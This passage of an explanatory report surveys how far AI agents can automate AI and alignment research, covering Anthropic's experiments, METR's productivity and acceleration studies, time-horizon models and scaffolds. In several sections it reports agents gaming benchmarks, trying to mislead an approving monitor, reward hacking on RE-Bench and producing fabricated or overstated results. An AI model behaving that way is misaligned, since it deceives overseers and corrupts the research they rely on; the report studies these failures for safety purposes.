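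The comparison favours the agent, though. Petri provided an independent check in the experiments on single failures, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself. Anthropic says that the agent's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to prepare a model for every kind of use, while Sonnet 5 had to deal with only ten failures. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to a model's overall alignment.

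Anthropic presents the test as a step towards having weaker models align stronger ones. However, the two models were close in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and the Opus checkpoint scoring 158. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could align a much more capable successor.

### Thirty-nine cheating attempts

A monitor running on Opus 4.8 searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent submitted the same method again, hoping to score higher by luck, much as Epoch AI's agents did. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues didn't select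 it.

The true number could be higher, since the monitor and the agents were the same model and might share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. In one transcript, an agent planned how to defend training data that it knew resembled a benchmark. Anthropic warns that future models may reveal less. Current agents also performed poorly on the test of locating reward hacks in *Aligning Autoresearch*, which is another reason for caution.

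### People still chose the problem and the score

Anthropic's researchers chose the problems, models and benchmarks in both experiments. They decided which shortcuts counted as cheating and how much lost capability was acceptable. Human researchers introduced the PGR metric in 2023. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation for the April study, and that the result doesn't mean its models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

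Before either experiment, Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which questions matter, rather than carrying out the work. Africa, who later graded one of the papers in the shadow evaluation, doubted that AI could replace human judgement in those tasks within 18 months. Wen and colleagues largely agree, and expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can score better on without gaming them. Agents don't seem ready to take over that design work, since METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

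The most detailed outside criticism comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the April study as an example of early automation, in which agents improve a metric and people decide what the improvement means. It argues that interpreting the improvement is harder than producing it, and that mistakes in interpretation could be catastrophic even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

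Their argument starts from the fact that releasing a powerful model and waiting for harm is not a safe way to find out whether it is aligned. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals about the model. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Some of these may be ones a person would never make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test to the model. Even if every result is correct, people may become overconfident if they treat many similar results as independent evidence. The August agents' reliance on one technique for sycophancy shows how easily agents can produce similar results.

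Chen and colleagues cite this argument to defend their own study. In August they wrote that their setting was comparatively safe because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decided whether a fix worked. In the later version they say only that the benchmarks were specified in advance. This is more accurate because someone still had to decide that those benchmarks represented deception or sycophancy well enough, and the deception audit shows how much can depend on that decision.

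Anthropic ran both studies, and its own models did the work. It has published the code for each, but no outside group appears to have reported replicating either by early December 2026. The April experiment used small, freely available models and cost about $18,000, so a university laboratory could afford to repeat it. A replication could also give human researchers the same scoring server to test their own ideas.

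## How much agents speed up researchers and AI companies

In Anthropic's experiments, agents worked alone on problems that came with a way to score results. Researchers more often use agents as assistants on their own projects, so a safety team would want to know how much faster its people work with them. High task scores aren't enough to determine this. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, agents fix problems in real open-source software, and automated tests check the fixes. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. The score doesn't include the time someone would need to find and correct the problems in those fixes.

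### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had the tools of early 2025 and already knew the code well, so an agent new to the code had a lot to learn before it could save them time.

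In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

In February 2026, METR concluded that the data were unreliable and started to redesign the study. The main problem was that developers were reluctant to work without AI, which kept many of the people and tasks that AI helps most out of the study. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of the first five and five hours on each of the others, which cuts her total from 100 hours to 70, a saving of 30%. If she submits only the first five, the measured saving would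 be 10%.

The study had other problems too. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they couldn't easily say how long either had taken. METR thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

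### Two models on the same task

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided some of these problems. All the participants worked on the same fine-tuning script, so they couldn't hold back the tasks that suit AI, and nobody had to work without an AI model. METR found that people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, which is the speed-up of 1.8 described at the start.

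This figure measures time saved, and the resulting scripts may differ much less in speed. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 make the script 3.0 times faster in four hours but only 3.1 times faster after eight, because the easy improvements have run out. If people with Fable 5 reach 3.1 times after 4.4 hours and 3.2 times after eight, the speed-up is still 1.8, but their final script is only about 3% faster. On a task where results keep improving steadily with more work, the same speed-up would mean a much larger difference between the final results.

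The measured time also includes only the hours when the person is working. That makes sense if researchers' time is the scarce resource, but it leaves out the cost of computing and any time the agent spends working alone. Participants could also quickly tell whether a change had helped by timing the script. A newer model might save much less time when people have to work out whether the agent's answer is right. METR describes the study as a pilot of a method, and its research notes get less review than its full papers, so the 1.8 is best read as a first estimate for one kind of task.

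### Eight times as much code

AI companies have published much larger figures about their own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

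Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code would imply for research as a whole. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025, and then applied several standard economic models. All of them put the gain from coding agents alone at more than twofold. A simple model of this general kind is:

research output = (amount of code)^s × (amount of other work)^(1 − s)

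If coding has a weight s of one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code produces twice as much research, because 8^(1/3) is 2. But if agents write twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, useful code increases only fourfold, and research output increases about 1.6 times. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Claims about productivity are also hard to compare because people define productivity differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict definition. A company gets a fourfold gain from AI if it would do just as well with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. An engineer who produces eight times as much code could still fall well short of a fourfold gain by this definition. The essay responds to a fourfold figure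 that Anthropic had said it took seriously, and its author thinks a gain that large, defined this way, is very unlikely.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR looked for evidence of faster progress in Anthropic's own records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not test the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

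METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed.

The main public evidence is an index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before and 19 points a year afterwards, progress would be 1.9 times as fast. The answer depends heavily on how METR does the analysis:

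| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using private evidence as well | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The interval also depends on one assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range in the second row, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

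METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have underrated its earlier models. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the others' models distorts the comparison. Which explanation is right matters a lot, because 1.4 times the old pace would be a 40% increase, while 1.9 times would be a 90% increase.

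Unreleased models strengthen the case that progress has accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding the newer internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also notes that this makes a single jump a poor explanation, whereas the public models alone could be explained by a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and progress at the old rate otherwise. However, Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make its later progress look faster by comparison, and its benchmarks are close to saturated.

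### How much of it is due to AI

A company's progress can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance, such as hiring more people, buying more computing power or adopting a better training method. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and the apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

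METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, as estimated, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72). METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

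Readers can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic says it withheld confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

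Outsiders have good reason to be less certain than METR, because the published index is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling, and METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and that independence gives its judgement some credibility. But it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

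METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. This omission is especially unfortunate for safety research, because the assessment now shows roughly how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising, but not whether its safety work has sped up or has the computing power it would need to do so.

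### The threshold in Anthropic's risk report

Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

METR also read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall factor was already above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

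The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic has attached a commitment to the figure of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling risks from more capable models. Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

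METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Speedup estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so benchmark data alone can't show whether Anthropic's is above or below two. A company that waits for clear proof could pass the threshold months before it acts.

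METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that asked too few staff and used overly coarse questions. METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research by itself. By November, METR's assessment was mainly about that possibility.

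### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt, a technology news site, covered the report in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

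That 88% measures how independently the AI works, not how much time it saves. A change counts as needing a person whether an engineer spent a minute pointing the agent in the right direction or a day writing half the code. Anthropic's AI also depends on people, since METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs that this might change. The two companies therefore disagree less about what AI can do alone than about whether people using it are producing better models faster.

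Part of the gap could come from a real difference between the companies, since one may have put agents to better use or had a slower period to recover from. The difference may also be narrowing. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing progress since the October report, or gains too small to show up clearly in an index.

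In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. This is plausible, since post-training has many steps that an agent can run and score. But weeks saved on one project don't translate directly into a rate of progress. If the researchers would otherwise have finished in two months, saving three weeks makes that project about 1.5 times as fast. And if the smaller model was a side project, OpenAI's next leading model may not have been ready any sooner.

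The example also shows an agent helping researchers rather than replacing them. On PostTrainBench, an agent running on the same model worked alone and fell well short of the companies' own versions. An agent can still save an expert team weeks of work even if it can't match the team by itself.

### Why the figures disagree

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company's models would not improve twelve times as fast.

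One reason is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl originally applied to computers with several processors. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the total gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 20 working days: eight for coding and analysis, four for reading and deciding what to do, and eight waiting for training runs to finish. If agents make coding and analysis twelve times faster, those eight days shrink to about two thirds of a day. The project then takes 12.7 days, a speed-up of about 1.6. Even if coding and analysis took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.67. For the same twelvefold gain to double the project's pace, coding and analysis would have to make up about 55% of the original time.

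The law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same project in the same way. But she might start a second project while she waits for the training run, or test five ideas when she previously had time for only one. This can make AI more valuable than the formula implies, though it can also make AI look more valuable than it is, because the extra ideas are often ones she had sensibly left until last.

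In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for a company's progress and that the speed figures are probably too high. Value is harder to judge, though, and METR's earlier trial showed that developers can be badly wrong even about how much AI speeds them up.

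Depending on the benchmark, results can also differ between two companies, or between a company's index and its daily work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test on Epoch AI's own work with newer models. None of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A model can therefore gain many points on such an index and still not be good enough for an employer to give it a whole job.

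Growing compute further complicates the comparison, because a company's progress comes from both better methods and more compute. Cotra argues that AI must be helping researchers much more than twofold if it has doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Suppose that better methods and more training compute each used to double effective computing power once a year. Doubling the overall pace would mean going from two doublings a year to four. If compute still contributes only one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If methods had instead contributed two of every three doublings, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

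Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and also computing for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing for experiments)

Tripling the rate of research with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase, which would take four to nine times the labour. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. This is a gain in Redwood Research's strict sense, equivalent to each researcher doing everything ten times as fast. Hiring nine more people per researcher would help less, since they would have to coordinate.

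Cotra points out that ten is close to the twelve in the Slack polls, but the match is weak support for either number. The polls were informal, and her result depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with computing. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, the model requires researchers to be about 6 times as productive if labour and computing have equal weight, 3.7 times if labour has a weight of 0.7, and about 21 times if it has a weight of 0.3.

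## Where agents stall, and why

The best agents can finish many tasks that would take a person a week, but they do worse than people at some jobs that need judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments. The table lists the main tests, roughly in order of how quickly an agent could check its score. The comparisons in the last column differ widely. For example, in the test on ten alignment failures, the people could not run experiments.

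| Test | How clear the score is | How fast feedback comes | Length of the work | Who grades it | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR speedrun | A running time, which agents can game | Seconds | Up to 100 million tokens | Program, then people | One of three models beat the record, by 7.6% |
| RE-Bench | A number, usually visible | Minutes on many tasks | 2 to 32 hours | Program | In 2024, ahead at 2 hours and behind at 32; by 2026, above the reference solutions on average |
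| Ten alignment failures | Several benchmarks each | After about 30 minutes of training | Up to 48 hours | Program | Ahead on all seven failures for which people proposed ideas |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | A number, with unlimited checks | After each training run | Five days | Program | PGR of 0.97 against 0.23 |
| PostTrainBench | A number | After each training run | 10 hours | Program, with an AI auditor | 39.0 against 51.1 for the companies' versions |
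| MLE-bench | A number, hidden until the end | Agents must hold back data and test themselves | 24 hours | Program | Medals in about 70% of attempts |
| InnovationEval | A number that varies between runs | Probably hours | 3,000 GPU-hours | Program, then people | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Designing evaluations for METR | No score | When staff grade the design | One design | METR staff | No design judged useful |
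| Two unpublished papers | No score | AI reviews of drafts | Six days | The original researchers | Both papers rejected |

Task length doesn't explain these results well. Agents with a scoring server far outperformed two researchers in five days, while agents with six days and no score produced two papers that were rejected. But having a score isn't enough for agents to succeed, since they fell short on PostTrainBench and InnovationEval, which both have one.

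### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, agents often failed before they reached the interesting part of a task. Most of their RE-Bench solutions scored close to zero. Broken software and missing files now rarely stop the best agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* followed an earlier project by the same team, in which a similar set-up with the older Opus 4.6 built and released an iOS app without human help.

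Agents still have some of their old habits, such as leaving resources unused. The RE-Bench agents of 2024 left processors idle, and the two agents that wrote papers in 2026 left more than half of their model budgets unspent. According to a note on PostTrainBench's leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue every time it stopped early. Agents also still cling to their first approach, and some still cheat.

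### Errors that add up

A longer task has more places to go wrong. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this idea into a simple model. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need:

success = 0.5^(t / T50)

Here t is the task's length and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a four-hour task, 25% on an eight-hour task and 12.5% on a twelve-hour task. Setting success to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

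t = T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × T50

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, failing any of them fails the whole task, and agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model roughly fitted the agents of early 2025. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes; METR estimated 15. It did worse on GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the LessWrong forum, reports METR's estimates as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

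A constant failure rate fits people even worse. The people in METR's original study had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance of completing a twelve-hour task. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from his formula.) They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing their mistakes. He also noted that the figures mix people of different ability, and the strongest would keep the average up on long tasks.

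In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that survives the first hour is more likely to survive the next. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he puts the typical agent's k at about 0.6.

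The formulas give quite different predictions for an agent with a four-hour horizon. The third column uses METR's curve with a typical gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and the last column is for a person with the same horizon.

| | Constant rate | Falling rate, k = 0.6 | METR's curve | Person, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance on a 15-minute task | 96% | 88% | 90% | 78% |
| Chance on a one-hour task | 84% | 74% | 75% | 66% |
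| Chance on a 16-hour task | 6% | 20% | 25% | 31% |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes | 11 minutes |

Hamilton's falling-rate formula and METR's curve give nearly the same results here. Each fitted seven of the 14 models better, so the data don't favour either. They differ widely at high reliability, where Ord notes that Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Estimates for single models are also noisy. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5's k to be closer to a human's, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon ordinary, but it was similar to the other agents'.

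Differences in task difficulty, rather than agents becoming less likely to fail as they work, could explain the falling failure rate. METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, and Hamilton warns that the data barely allow anyone to tell the two apart. If an agent fails some tasks almost at once and rarely fails others, the average failure rate will fall with length even if the rate within each task is constant.

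Repeated runs suggest that these differences between tasks matter a lot. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task usually had the same outcome. If failures were mostly bad luck at individual steps, an agent that failed a task would often pass it on a second try. An agent that fails the same two-hour task every time probably lacks something the task needs. Accumulated errors may explain why success generally falls with task length, but they don't help much in predicting which tasks an agent will fail.

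### Feedback on the work

The time a task takes people is also a weaker predictor of whether models succeed at it outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to repeat its analysis on video-understanding tasks, which found little relationship between the two. They also cite a later study that found a similarly weak link across many kinds of paid work.

Fast feedback fits the results in the table better. An agent can make dozens of quick attempts and use the score to choose which one to keep. In Anthropic's work on deception and jailbreaks, agents overtook the best human proposals only by running experiments. Without a score, an agent has to judge for itself whether its work is good. The team that tested agents on unpublished papers reports from its other experiments that leading models now complete more tasks but are still poor at telling whether they have completed one.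 The team's AI referee was also too generous, mostly giving weak rejections to papers that the human experts rejected outright.

This explanation fits InnovationEval less well, because its agents had a score and a budget for roughly 125 sizeable training runs. The agents working on alignment failures tried about 150 methods for a typical failure, which isn't many more. Luck may explain part of the difference in results, because it could move an InnovationEval score by more than a small improvement would. The alignment agents also started with badly behaved models that had plenty of room to improve, whereas the InnovationEval agents had to beat a strong existing method.

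Feedback also helps only if the agent learns from it. In an Epoch AI experiment that the same team describes, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game and could write down lessons between games, but they were no better after 30 games. A losing player knows the result but has to work out which of many moves caused it, much as a researcher has to work out why an experiment failed.

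### What developers have trained for

Agents may do well on scored tasks because developers have trained them on so many. The acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models is consistent with this explanation. On three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, capabilities rose about two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier models. Progress did not speed up on a fourth measure, WeirdML.

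WeirdML complicates the explanation because a program scores its solutions too. Models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models much to work within such tight limits. If so, automatic scoring makes it possible to train models for a task, but progress still depends on whether developers do so. The evidence is limited, since Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

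Agents improved about as fast on METR's messier software tasks as on its tidier ones, but a program scored both kinds. Designing evaluations is work with no ready score. METR rated newer models higher at it than models from a year earlier, though its staff judged none of the designs useful. If models are improving at such work, either some skills carry over from scored work or developers have found ways to train on work without a ready score.

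One such way would be to use an AI reviewer's rating as the score. This could work if models are better at judging research than at doing it, and the AI reviews of the two unpublished papers are slight evidence that they are. But with a poor reviewer, agents would learn to write papers that get high ratings whether or not the research is good.

How long agents keep stalling may depend on whether the cause is a lack of training or a lack of feedback. Better training could fix weak judgement, perhaps within a model generation or two. But if agents succeed mainly because they can check a score as they work, they may keep struggling on tasks where nobody can provide one. Testers could separate the two causes by giving the same task to two groups of agents and showing the score to only one group, but none of the tests in the table did this.

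### Committing to a plan too early

The RE-Bench agents of 2024 got stuck on their first approach, and newer agents still do this. In one of METR's runs in early 2026, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. METR (2026) speculates that the model has a strong tendency to tick items off a list and to avoid unticking them.

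Instructions did little to change this in the test with unpublished papers. Agents had explored too little in trial runs, so the team barred them from writing a paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. Both agents still dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours.

The agents could correct some of their own mistakes. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But it did not question its overall plan. People's lower k in Hamilton's analysis could mean that they recover better than agents when a whole approach fails, though a mix of stronger and weaker people could produce the same value.

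Early commitment can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol did the opposite in the repeat of the TabPFN task and also failed. It kept moving between hypotheses until it had spent most of its budget. Deciding whether to keep exploring or stop is hard, and it depends on judging how promising the current idea is. A score makes that judgement much easier, which may be why early commitment does less damage on the scored tests.

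### Whether a better scaffold would help

Some critics think METR's results partly reflect the scaffolds it uses. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in late 2025 came from two scaffolds that many programmers use, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's tests miss this gain.

In February 2026, METR again compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds. Its simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the model take one action, see the result and repeat. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and still others rate the proposals before the best one is carried out. Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and ReAct. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code was ahead in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference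 was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

This is good evidence that Claude Code and Codex didn't give their models a much higher time horizon. It is weaker evidence about everyday use, because programmers check on these products as they work, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

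A scaffold designed for the job can substantially improve an agent's performance. GLM-5.2 did much better on PostTrainBench in a scaffold built for post-training than in a general one. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that handing parts of a job to subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8 to 91.9. That removes more than a quarter of the remaining failures. A poor match between model and scaffold can also ruin a run. GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use the OpenClaw scaffold effectively in early trials with the unpublished papers, so the team switched to Opus 4.8.

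All these gains came on scored tasks. The only comparison of scaffolds on open-ended research is a single repeat of the TabPFN task, which also changed the model and failed in much the same ways. The earlier success with the iOS app also suggests that OpenClaw was not the only cause of the failures. Nobody has yet shown that a better scaffold can give agents the judgement they lack.

### Cheating and overstated results

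Cheating is a separate problem, because it can affect work that looks successful. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks. METR's main suggested explanation was that RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring program, which made the score easier to fake and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different scaffolds for the two sets.

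Asking a model not to reward hack may not help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, lists a reward-hacking rate of 80% with a task's original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The increase might be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't prevent reward hacking.

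By June 2026, cheating had made one model impossible to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. Buntz gives the figures:

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

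METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. In its documentation for the model, OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results.

Other 2026 figures are much lower. Anthropic's monitor found cheating attempts in 2.4% of its alignment agents' transcripts, and the team that tested agents on unpublished papers found no significant reward hacking. These figures can't be used to rank models, because the testers used different tasks, definitions and monitors.

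Even a low rate of cheating matters when someone runs many attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt has a 2.4% chance of cheating, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one cheat is about 70% in 50 attempts and 97% in 150. A successful cheat will often score among the highest, so keeping the top result tends to select it. Anthropic's agents did better than this reasoning suggests, since only one cheating attempt reached the top three on any leaderboard.

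AI monitors can take over some of the checking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found that a language model judge was very good at spotting unambiguous cases, and that hidden extra tests added little. The study also found explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code.

Overstated reports are harder to catch. The misleading write-ups from InnovationEval contained nothing directly untrue, so a monitor that looks for false statements would probably have passed them. Someone had to read the transcripts to work out which gains came from luck.

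## When agents could do useful empirical safety research

An agent is useful to a safety researcher if it saves more expert time than it uses. Checking its results may take more expert time than any other part of delegating the work.

### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task would take an expert H hours. She gives it to an agent that succeeds with probability p, then spends V hours checking the result. If the result is good, she has finished. If it isn't, she does the task herself. On average she spends:

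V + (1 − p)H

This is less than H when V < pH.

For a 16-hour task and an agent that succeeds half the time, pH is eight hours. If checking takes three hours, the researcher spends 3 + 8 = 11 hours on average and saves five. If checking takes ten hours, she spends 18 and loses two, although the agent is just as capable. V should also include the time she spends explaining the task. The formula ignores any code she can use from a failed attempt.

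H has to be the time the task would take her, whereas METR's horizons are based on the time it would take a newcomer. At the 5- to 18-fold ratio METR found, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might take her between two and eight. If the agent succeeds half the time, checking has to take less than about one to four hours. That is not long to check a week of somebody else's work, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon could still be little help on a project she knows well.

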